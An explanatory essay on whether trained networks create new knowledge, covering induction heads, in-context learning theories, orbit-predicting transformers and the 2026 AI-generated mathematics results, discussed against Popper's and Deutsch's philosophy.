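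Zenil and colleagues tested 26 language models with up to 35 billion weights on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. For comparison, they built a mixture of 177,591 short programs. "Output 1 forever" takes 3.58 bits and gets a tenth of the programs' total weight, while each of the longest programs takes 20.43 bits and gets less than a millionth. They added a predictor that only counts how often each digit has appeared, with a weight of 0.1. By the reasoning behind Sterkenburg's guarantee, this mixture can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind the digit-counter. After 24 digits of each language model's worst sequence, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the digit-counter, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128.

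The 3.32-bit limit is less decisive than it looks, because it follows from the weight of 0.1 that the researchers chose. As they acknowledge, a mixture that gave the digit-counter a smaller weight could fall further behind and still have Solomonoff's kind of guarantee. Longer sequences are a better test, since the gap must eventually stop growing for any mixture that includes the digit-counter. Over 256 digits, the gap settled at between 7 and 13 bits for three models but kept growing for three others. This evidence is also imperfect, because the researchers ignored any probability that a model gave to tokens other than the three digits. For one model that was as much as 83 per cent, and the three models whose gap settled were those that gave the most probability to other tokens. The researchers also promote their own methods of searching for programs as an alternative.

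Young now thinks that the comparison, including his own earlier version, leaves out training. Solomonoff induction predicts how one sequence will continue and has no separate stage for learning from other sequences. Joining the training texts into one long sequence might introduce patterns from their order that the texts themselves don't have. Young proposes a version that starts with weights on many universal languages and uses the training texts to revise them. This version is also a form of Solomonoff induction, and its average excess error per text is guaranteed to fall towards zero as the number of training texts grows. The original method is closer to what a language model does after training, when its parameters are fixed and it continues the text in the prompt.

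## Learning from examples in the prompt

A trained language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with this prompt:

> maison → house, chat → cat, chien →

A model such as GPT-3 continues with "dog". The prompt contains no instruction to translate, so the model has to infer the task from the two finished pairs. The weights stay the same, so nothing carries over to the next prompt.

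The example doesn't show how much the model learns from the prompt. Its training data included plenty of French, so the pairs may only indicate which existing ability to use. To rule this out, researchers use random tokens or random numbers, which no model can have learned in advance. A model that still generalises correctly must have a method of induction. Unlike the networks described earlier, which learned an algorithm for adding, such a model has learned an algorithm for learning from examples.

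### Induction heads

Each attention layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. A head compares tokens in its own way and copies information from earlier positions to later ones. Two heads in different layers can work together to continue a repeated sequence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, uses the sequence A B C A B, where C comes next if the pattern repeats. The earlier head marks each token with the one before it:

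| Position | Token | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | after A |
| 3 | C | after B |
| 4 | A | after C |
| 5 | B | after A |

The current token, in position 5, is B. The later head attends to the earlier position marked "after B", which is position 3, and makes the C there more probable as the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) call the later head an induction head in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. It depends on the earlier head because, without that head's mark, position 3 would contain no information that a B came before it.

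The procedure works for any tokens, so it isn't a table of common word pairs. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model the same random sequence twice and checking which heads help it repeat the sequence.

Induction heads are named by analogy with inductive reasoning, but they do only a small part of what philosophers mean by induction. An induction head makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed the current token last time, much as Hume's habit makes people expect heat when they see a flame. It doesn't infer a general rule. After 2, 4, 6, 8, exact copying suggests no next number, because 8 has not appeared earlier in the sequence.

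Copying can also make a model's predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson and colleagues found that models got worse at predicting "Potter" there after they formed induction heads, although they got better at completing later mentions of the Dursleys.

### When induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at different stages of training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's error was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared during the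 same period. One-layer models never formed them and never became much better at in-context learning.

Induction heads and in-context learning might appear together because of a common cause, so the researchers changed the architecture to let heads match on the previous token directly, which removes the need for a second layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, the researchers had mainly correlations, and they described their case as suggestive.

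In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified version of the process. The time before an induction head formed grew with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadrupled the time.

### How much they account for

Some heads that copy random sequences also match more abstract patterns. Olsson and colleagues gave a 13-billion-weight model lines such as "June grape: 1", "blue pear: 3" and "July bird: 0". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. One induction head directed about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the same type as the current one, even though the words were often different. This made it plausible that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models too.

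Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found otherwise. They compared induction heads with heads that carry a "function vector", a set of numbers that represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding these numbers to a model's internal activity often lets the model do the task without useful examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt disabled each kind of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, then gave the models ten examples of a task and a new question. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy little more than disabling random heads did, as long as the function-vector heads stayed intact.

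The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams measured different things. When Yin and Steinhardt used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in error between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Some heads also act as both types. This may explain why Crosbie and Shutova, cited in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), found that removing the top induction heads significantly impaired performance on many tasks.

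Later experiments support a division of labour among attention heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that function-vector heads matter more for learning tasks from examples, while induction heads eventually matter more for predicting later tokens in models that reuse layers or gain them during training. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found that removing induction heads impaired models' ability to recall items in order more than removing random heads did. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that copying in small models also depends on neurons outside the attention heads. Removing the neurons in the same layer as the top induction head impaired copying about as much as removing the head, or more.

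Induction heads, the simpler mechanism, may help function-vector heads develop. In the models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but no function-vector head turned into an induction head.

### Regression problems in the prompt

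Garg and colleagues trained transformers to find numerical rules. A simple prompt might be "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 5 →", where the answer is 15 because the rule is y = 3x. The next prompt would use another multiplier, so the model would have to work out the rule from the examples instead of relying on an answer stored in its weights. The actual problems had 20 inputs and 20 hidden multipliers, which the researchers drew at random for each prompt.

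Twenty examples are just enough to determine 20 multipliers. After 20 examples, the transformer's error was 0.02, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1. After 40, it was 0.0006. Its training had included 32 million sets of multipliers, but even the best of them would have given an error of about 0.2 on a new problem, so the transformer was not choosing from a stored list. Other transformers learned decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes/no questions, from as few as 100 examples. They did better than two standard tree-learning methods on these problems.

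Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, limited the number of rules in the training data. With up to about 64 rules, the transformer treated every prompt as if it followed one of them, and it did badly on new rules. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, further training brought it closer to ridge regression, a standard method that fits a rule to the examples while penalising large multipliers. Ridge regression works for rules that never occurred in training.

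### Gradient descent inside the network

One proposal is that a transformer finds the rule by carrying out gradient descent as it reads the prompt. Suppose the prompt gives x = 1, y = 3 and asks for y when x = 2. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.5, one step of gradient descent on y = wx moves w to 3, so the prediction is 6. Multiplying the new input by the old input and the old answer gives the same result: 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. With several examples, one can add up these products. Attention similarly compares the current token with earlier ones and adds up information from them according to how well they match. A layer could therefore take a step of gradient descent on a temporary rule while the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

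*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports strong evidence that small attention-only transformers learn to use gradient descent when trained on simple regression problems. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that being able to run an algorithm doesn't guarantee that training will find it. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a different method, which also uses information about how the slope changes. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises work by Akyürek and colleagues in which transformers' answers closely matched those of gradient descent and ridge regression, but matching answers can't show which steps produced them.

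Language models are a harder case. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that the regression transformers were trained only on problems in the format of the test, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text. The weights that others constructed by hand to perform gradient descent also contain far more zeros than those of real models. Gradient descent on the average error gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when the researchers reordered eight examples. These findings count against a general equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent, but they don't refute the results for small regression models.

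### Are the predictions Bayesian?

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a different account, in which a language model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. For the French prompt, the concept would be translation into English. This account describes the model's answers but does not specify how the model computes them. It is therefore compatible with gradient descent, which a network could use to calculate a Bayesian prediction.

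Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compare two Bayesian methods: a memorising one, whose prior covers only the tasks in the training data, and a generalising one, whose prior covers every task of the same kind. In one experiment, the tasks were urns of coloured balls. Suppose the training data contains two urns, with 90 and 10 per cent red balls, and the test is a new urn from which 60 of 100 draws are red. The memorising method assigns nearly all the probability to the 90 per cent urn, so it gives the next ball a 0.9 probability of being red. The generalising method is the add-one predictor that Putnam's recipe defeated with the sequence 010101, and it gives red a probability of (60 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 0.6. A transformer learned a version of this predictor from data.

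The same distinction explains why Raventós and colleagues call ridge regression "non-Bayesian". It is the best Bayesian method if the multipliers may be any numbers drawn from a bell curve, but not for someone who knows that only the training rules can occur.

According to Wurgaft and colleagues, which method a transformer uses depends on how well each method fits the training data and how complex the method is. A formula based on this trade-off, with three adjustable numbers, predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. With a moderate number of training tasks, the transformers generalised first and memorised later, the reverse of grokking. Memorising fit the training data better than the general method in these experiments, but not in Power and colleagues' run on division.

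Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models on a requirement that any Bayesian method must meet when the order of the data doesn't matter. Its predictions must stay the same on average after it adds data it generated itself, because invented data contain no new information. For example, after a coin lands heads once, the add-one rule gives heads a probability of 2/3. If the rule then generates the second toss, its probability of heads on the third becomes 3/4 after a generated heads and 1/2 after a generated tails. Since it generates heads with probability 2/3, the average is still 2/3. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this requirement in some settings, particularly when they generated long sequences. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

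In reply, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, trace the effects of order to the way transformers represent each token's position. They also found that models' predictions were closer to Bayesian ones than to raw frequencies, especially when there were few examples. After one toss that lands heads, for example, the raw frequency of heads is 100 per cent. They claim only that transformers are Bayesian on average. An individual prediction can still depend on the order of the examples when order should make no difference, so Falck and colleagues' objection to exact Bayesian inference stands.

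### A method of induction that nobody supplied

Whichever account is right, the regression transformers have a method for getting from examples to new cases that their designers didn't write. Raventós and colleagues observe that the transformer's method is "not built into its architecture or training process". Their experiment meets the earlier test for what programmers left unspecified. When they kept the code the same and changed the number of training rules, the transformer went from a method that works only for those rules to one that works for others too. So a learning machine can use methods of induction that its designers didn't supply.

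Miller argues that learning anything from experience requires a prior general idea. This is true of learning from a prompt, because an induction head already embodies the expectation that sequences will repeat before the prompt arrives. But the network acquired that expectation from earlier examples; it was neither inborn nor a person's guess. Miller can reply, correctly, that training needed biases of its own, and these affected the result. Raventós and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of rules needed for the general method, while adding layers increased it. Still, the designers supplied only a way of acquiring methods, not the methods themselves.

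A critic may also object that people arranged the training data so that such a method would succeed, as Popper's builder arranged the steel and copper balls. This is true of the regression experiments, where every training sequence was a regression problem, and *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) even recommends generating tasks to give a learner a desired bias. But people can set a problem without knowing or supplying its solution. Raventós and colleagues also calculated that the memorising method would have had a lower training error than the general one, although the difference became small as the number of rules grew.

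The objection is weaker still for language models, because nobody arranged ordinary text to teach in-context learning. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) identifies features of data that encourage it: items that come in clusters, a large number of rare items, and items whose meaning varies. Natural language has all of these. "Dursley" is rare in English but frequent in one book, so copying from earlier in the text is useful there. The method needed such regularities in the data to develop. The architecture mattered too, since the same kinds of data did not produce in-context learning in recurrent networks, which include LSTMs.

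### Does success in training justify the method?

By the end of training, the learned method has worked on millions of sequences. That is a reason to trust it on the next prompt only if the next prompt resembles the earlier ones, which Hume said nobody could establish without circular reasoning. The circular argument has an extra step here, because we can justify the copying rule by appealing to gradient descent, which selected it, rather than to the rule itself. But then one can ask why the methods that gradient descent selects should go on working, and appealing to gradient descent's past success starts Popper's regress. Engineers face the same problem when they design systems that learn how to learn. *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022), an introduction to such systems, notes that every new level of learning brings its own assumptions and that there is "no end to this nesting".

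A transformer's past success may not reveal where its method fails. Garg and colleagues' transformer remained accurate when they doubled the size of the new input, but its error gradually grew when they increased it further, even though the rule in the prompt stayed the same. Its method was reliable only near the sizes that had been common in training.

Training explains why a model has a method that suits its data. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) compares this kind of learning to evolution, which adapts organisms to the environments they encounter. A bird's inherited expectations may be useful because they helped its ancestors, but that doesn't guarantee its surroundings will stay the same. Training also doesn't always favour the method that generalises best. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments with a moderate number of urns, continued training replaced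 a method that works for any urn with one that works only for the urns in the training data.

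## What counts as new knowledge

Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer that learned to add modulo 113 by a method its programmers had not written. Whether that method was new knowledge depends on what "new" means, and people who argue about machine learning use the word in at least four ways. Knowledge can be unwritten, meaning that the designers did not put it into the system. It can be unstated, meaning that neither the training data nor any prompt contains it. It can be unknown, meaning that nobody had it before. And it can be a new explanation, which tells people why something is so.

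No one programmed the adding network's method, and the list of sums it was trained on contained nothing about circles or cosines. But the method relied on trigonometric formulas that people have known for centuries, and the network can't produce an explanation of why they work.

The claim that training gives a network knowledge its designers did not put there requires only unstated knowledge. Miller's argument that experience cannot suggest a rule is also about unstated knowledge, because nobody doubts that a machine can pick up a rule stated in its examples. Deutsch, however, is mainly talking about explanations.

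### New to whom?

Srinivasa Ramanujan, a largely self-taught Indian mathematician, independently worked out many theorems that European mathematicians had already published. Whether anyone already knew a result is a fact about history, and we can infer little from it about how the result was produced this time. Novelty matters mainly as evidence, because a machine can't have copied a result that nobody had.

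In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes the reply from Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems. On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing research that he had missed, which was useful to him but not new to mathematics.

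The First Proof challenge of February 2026 used ten research problems that their authors had already solved. At least a couple had been open for years before they were solved, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). If the authors had kept a solution to themselves, a model's correct proof would be unstated but already known to them. It would still be as good a sign of the model's ability as a proof of an equally hard open problem.

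A dispute about an enzyme system shows how difficult it can be to establish whether a finding was already known and whether a model contributed anything that hadn't been stated before. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, people already knew about the system. Whether Claude added anything would then depend on what the group had told it and whether that information played any part in the work Anthropic announced. Searching the training data wouldn't settle this, since findings can also reach a model through a prompt.

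The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge made a similar complaint that month, after OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), they alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, and OpenAI denied this.

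### Knowledge without a knower

Philosophers have traditionally treated knowledge as a kind of belief, and it is doubtful that a network that adds numbers has beliefs. Popper didn't think knowledge needed a believer. In a 1967 lecture, "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", he imagined a computer that prints books of logarithms. The books sit in libraries for years before anyone uses them, and nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Popper held that each figure is still knowledge in an objective sense, as long as somebody could understand the books.

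A network's weights can meet this requirement, since Nanda and colleagues deciphered enough of them to write down the formulas. But a table of logarithms contains claims that a reader can check, such as that the logarithm of 2 is about 0.301, whereas the weights contain no claims about any formula and only cause the network to behave much as if it were following one. Popper accepted something similar in living things, because he thought sense organs have expectations about the world built into them.

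In Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, a podcast conversation with two technology executives, Deutsch says that in most of the universe, large and powerful things push small ones around. He suggests that knowledge can be defined as information that breaks this pattern, as when a person with a stone axe fells a tree much heavier than they are. This definition doesn't mention claims or beliefs, and weights that recognise a face and unlock a steel door would seem to meet it.

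So critical rationalists can't easily deny that trained networks contain knowledge. They have a better case that it is not explanatory.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

Deutsch calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would stop it from accounting for the facts. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he compares two explanations of winter. In a Greek myth, the goddess Demeter makes the world cold every year while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. The story would work as well with different gods and a different reason for the cold. Astronomers explain winter by the tilt of the Earth's axis, and they can't keep that explanation without also accepting that Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

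A table of average temperatures predicts January weather better than the myth does, but it explains nothing, and anyone could change one entry without changing the others. Critics of predictive models point to this kind of weakness. In an earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch imagined an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but never gives reasons. Engineers could ask it whether their spacecraft would explode, but they would still have to design the spacecraft and, if the oracle predicted an explosion, work out what was wrong.

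The oracle shows that accurate predictions are not explanations, but it leaves open whether a predictor can contain something hard to vary. The adding network's method is hard to vary in one respect, since removing any of its five frequencies made the network's error much larger. But the method only gives the sums, and Deutsch would ask why they come out that way.

### What Deutsch has conceded about chatbots

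In his 2019 essay, Deutsch reserved the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge. He agreed with an old description of the computer as a totally obedient moron and said it fitted every program written up to then.

He is much warmer about chatbots in the conversation with Sana. They let him write perhaps twice as fast, and he expects AI to speed up progress greatly, as printing and the internet did. He says that language models are going in "a great direction", but he thinks it is almost the opposite of the direction that leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can think as people do. He has conceded that chatbots will help people create knowledge faster, but not that they create explanations.

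Gustav Söderström of Spotify, one of the interviewers, suggested to Deutsch that the simplest explanation is that chatbots do what we do, since their output looks very much like ours and engineers loosely copied their networks from the brain. Deutsch replied that people spend much of their time applying knowledge they already have. Adding 357 to 753 is mindless, for example, because the goal is fixed in advance. By contrast, a gardener has no fixed idea of the finished garden and keeps guessing what it should be while working on it.

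This answer protects Deutsch's view from almost anything a chatbot might produce, since he can always describe the output as an application of existing knowledge. Asked what would count as a sign of AGI, he said he would look for a published theory of what general intelligence is, not for anything in a machine. That is awkward for a follower of Popper, who admired theories with clear conditions for refutation. Popper did allow that people can criticise a philosophical theory that observation can't refute, so the view may still be reasonable. But the lack of a theory can't show that no program thinks. By Deutsch's own account, human thought evolved without anyone having a theory of it, and in a 2019 essay he considers evolving an AGI in a simulated environment. He objects that this would cause vast suffering, but doesn't claim that it couldn't work.

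### A transformer that predicts orbits

Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the sun. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

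A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next positions of planets from records of ten million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets, and the records gave their positions at regular intervals. The transformer's predictions were almost perfect even for solar systems it had not been trained on, with an R² above 0.9999. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

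In Newton's physics, the positions, velocities and masses at one moment determine what happens next. A network that had learned this physics should treat two situations alike when those quantities are nearly the same. The researchers made 100 small sets of examples in which the right answer was a simple function of these quantities. They trained a copy of the network briefly on each set and compared its answers for other orbits. The copies gave similar answers for situations in which these quantities were very different, and their answers differed when the quantities were nearly the same.

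The researchers then trained the network to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they gave it 1 per cent of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples. Three of the formulas didn't include distance, although doubling the distance should reduce the force to a quarter. When the researchers gave another model the true positions and masses, the program recovered Newton's law from that model's answers every time.

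Because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path, Vafa and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the network lacked the information it needed. For our solar system, they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. In the larger test, they included two known forces from every solar system in the test set. They also repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again failed to get Newton's law.

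In experiments with the board game Othello, researchers took networks that could already predict legal moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The networks often produced a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that they had kept only enough information to predict the next move, which was all their original training required.

### What the critics say

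In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the task. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so the network started with no information about which positions were close together. Training only partly made up for this, and a network that can't work out a planet's distance from the sun is unlikely to find a law that depends on it.

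Liu and colleagues built a simpler version with one planet and a fixed sun, in which the network received coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added small random errors to the positions in training, so that the network would learn to cope with its own mistakes, and varied how many past positions it could use. Then they checked how well a simple linear formula could read various quantities from its internal numbers:

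| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, when it is given 100 positions, and to compute Newton's force when it is given two. Suppose a planet moves along a line from 3 to 5. Without gravity, it would be at 7 after another step of the same length. If gravity holds it back to 6.9, the difference of 0.1 is roughly proportional to the force. A network given only the last two positions needs to compute little besides this force to predict the next one.

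The researchers limited the network to two positions because they knew that, in Newton's mechanics, the next position depends on the current one and the one before it. They therefore built in some knowledge of Newton's mechanics, though not the inverse-square law.

These results are good evidence that training a transformer to predict can lead it to represent Newton's force. They also give Deutsch some support. The networks given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than those given two, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked Kepler's method over Newton's. Liu and colleagues also had to know about forces before they could look for one, and they acknowledge that the network never outputs an equation. Vafa and colleagues warn that such searches can find quantities in a network but can't establish which ones it uses.

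Discovering a regularity seems to count as learning something new, even if no one can explain it. Kepler's elliptical orbits were a great discovery in 1609, decades before anyone could explain them. If a network found a similar regularity in data nobody understood, it would have produced new knowledge too.

### Can these systems form new hypotheses?

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used "abduction" for the step from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. A doctor who sees a rash and suspects measles reasons this way. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Erik Larson argues that machine learning is confined to induction and that nobody knows how to program abduction. Deutsch similarly complains that Bayesian updating can't produce novel guesses.

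Peirce described the step to a new hypothesis like this: a surprising fact C occurs; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. Critics have pointed out that A is already in the second premise. The argument gives someone a reason to take a hypothesis seriously after they have thought of it, but doesn't explain how they thought of it. Nobody has written down a procedure for how people think of hypotheses, so the lack of one doesn't distinguish people from machines.

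The doctor only had to choose from a list of known diseases, which programs can also do. The objection is more interesting if it means that machines can't produce an idea nobody has had. Mathematics is a good subject for testing this because a computer can check a proof before any person understands it.

### The mathematics of 2026

A test with a fixed budget suggested that such discoveries were possible but rare. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 open Erdős problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had collected to test AI models. As people and machines solve more of these problems, later models may learn the solutions from their training data. Epoch AI can correct for this by leaving out problems solved before a model's training data ended.

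OpenAI reported many more successes for a model it hadn't released. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, after posing about 4,000 problems to the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. These figures don't give a success rate, because the company published only the results it judged significant enough. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants it to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Willison (2026) had noticed the same gap in August when commenting on OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company said that each result had cost less than $2,000, but not how often it had spent that much without getting a result.

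Some of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. About 42 per cent of the main results have one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the others, OpenAI warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

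Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised fourteen more, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

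Lean can guarantee that a formal statement follows from the axioms of mathematics. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. This has caused trouble with two of the best-known results:

- OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem. OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.
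- In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Five physicists compared the Lean code with the problem and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, objects that the official problem statement explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results.

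On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be computed efficiently. Both companies supplied Lean versions. Three independently written checking programs accepted Anthropic's Lean version, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a full review by mathematicians.

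A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture bears most directly on whether machines can have new ideas. The conjecture is about which problems stay hard even when an approximate answer is enough. The proof also has a Lean version. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has tried to prove the conjecture for as long as he has known her. She said the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes specialists had been using. A code here is a way of writing information with deliberate redundancy. Rumours of the proof had already led three computer scientists to rush out a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

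Another manuscript answers a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and its answer is the opposite of what most specialists expected. If the proof is correct, the model can't have reached that answer by repeating the prevailing opinion in its training data.

So such systems can probably have new ideas. Larson could reply that a device inside a proof is not a hypothesis about the causes of a puzzling event. The results are little evidence of how well models form hypotheses in the natural sciences, where a program can't check a guess about the world without data.

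Some of the results also rely heavily on earlier work. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the problem's unsolved second part and guesses that its solution is far off.

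### Is a proof an explanation?

The sum of any three whole numbers in a row is divisible by 3. For instance, 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. One proof is that dividing the three numbers by 3 leaves remainders of 0, 1 and 2 in some order, and these add up to 3. Another is that the first number is one less than the middle one and the last is one more, so the sum is three times the middle number.

Both proofs are correct, but we learn more from the second. It also shows that five numbers in a row add up to five times the middle one, and it suggests why the pattern fails for four numbers, which have no middle one. For example, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, which isn't divisible by 4. Both proofs are hard to vary, since changing a step would ruin either of them, but the second explains more because it applies to other cases and shows what the result depends on.

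Deutsch makes a similar distinction about his own subject. He told Sana that he can prove line by line that Grover's quantum search algorithm works, but that he has no intuition of why it does. He surely wouldn't deny that the algorithm added to human knowledge.

Readers of many of the AI proofs are in a worse position than that. The five physicists had a 1,147-page version of the Yang–Mills proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand". When the Unique Games proof appeared, Aaronson thought that no human had yet understood it or almost any of the other AI proofs. Moshkovitz could not read the paper without help from an AI model. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* describes a common complaint among researchers that AI proves a theorem holds but often doesn't explain why.

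Popper would have to count a correct proof that nobody understands as knowledge, much like a figure in his unread books of logarithms, and as new knowledge if nobody had it before. Anyone who says that machines create no new knowledge must therefore mean that they create no new explanations. That claim is narrower, and it is harder to defend than it used to be. According to Root.cz, a number of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. An idea that solves several problems at once does some of what an explanation does. OpenAI also says that its model's disproof of an Erdős conjecture about distances, published in May, has already inspired further work.

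But people may be the ones who turn the proofs into explanations. Mathematicians often find a clearer proof years after the first one, and some are already using AI to help them read the proofs. Within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups had AI agents writing accounts of it in ordinary mathematical language, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*.

### Training, or guessing and checking?

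OpenAI produced the Navier–Stokes solution with about ten thousand cooperating AI agents, according to e15, rather than by running a trained network once. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the agents took 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. In the general method e15 describes, a language model produces one attempt after another and Lean rejects any that contain a faulty step. A critical rationalist can fairly call this method conjecture and refutation.

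But the guesses come from a trained network, and training makes them far more likely to produce a proof. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, with 50 logically valid moves at each step, only one of which leads towards the theorem. Lean accepts all 50 because it checks whether a move is valid, not whether it is useful. Someone who picks moves at random will find the proof about once in 10¹⁷⁰ attempts. A network that has learned to pick the right move 95 per cent of the time will find it about once in 170.

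Without checking, nobody could tell which of the network's 170 attempts to believe. Training explains why there is a good attempt among them, but the system needs checking to recognise it. Neither induction from examples nor conjecture and refutation alone accounts for the success.

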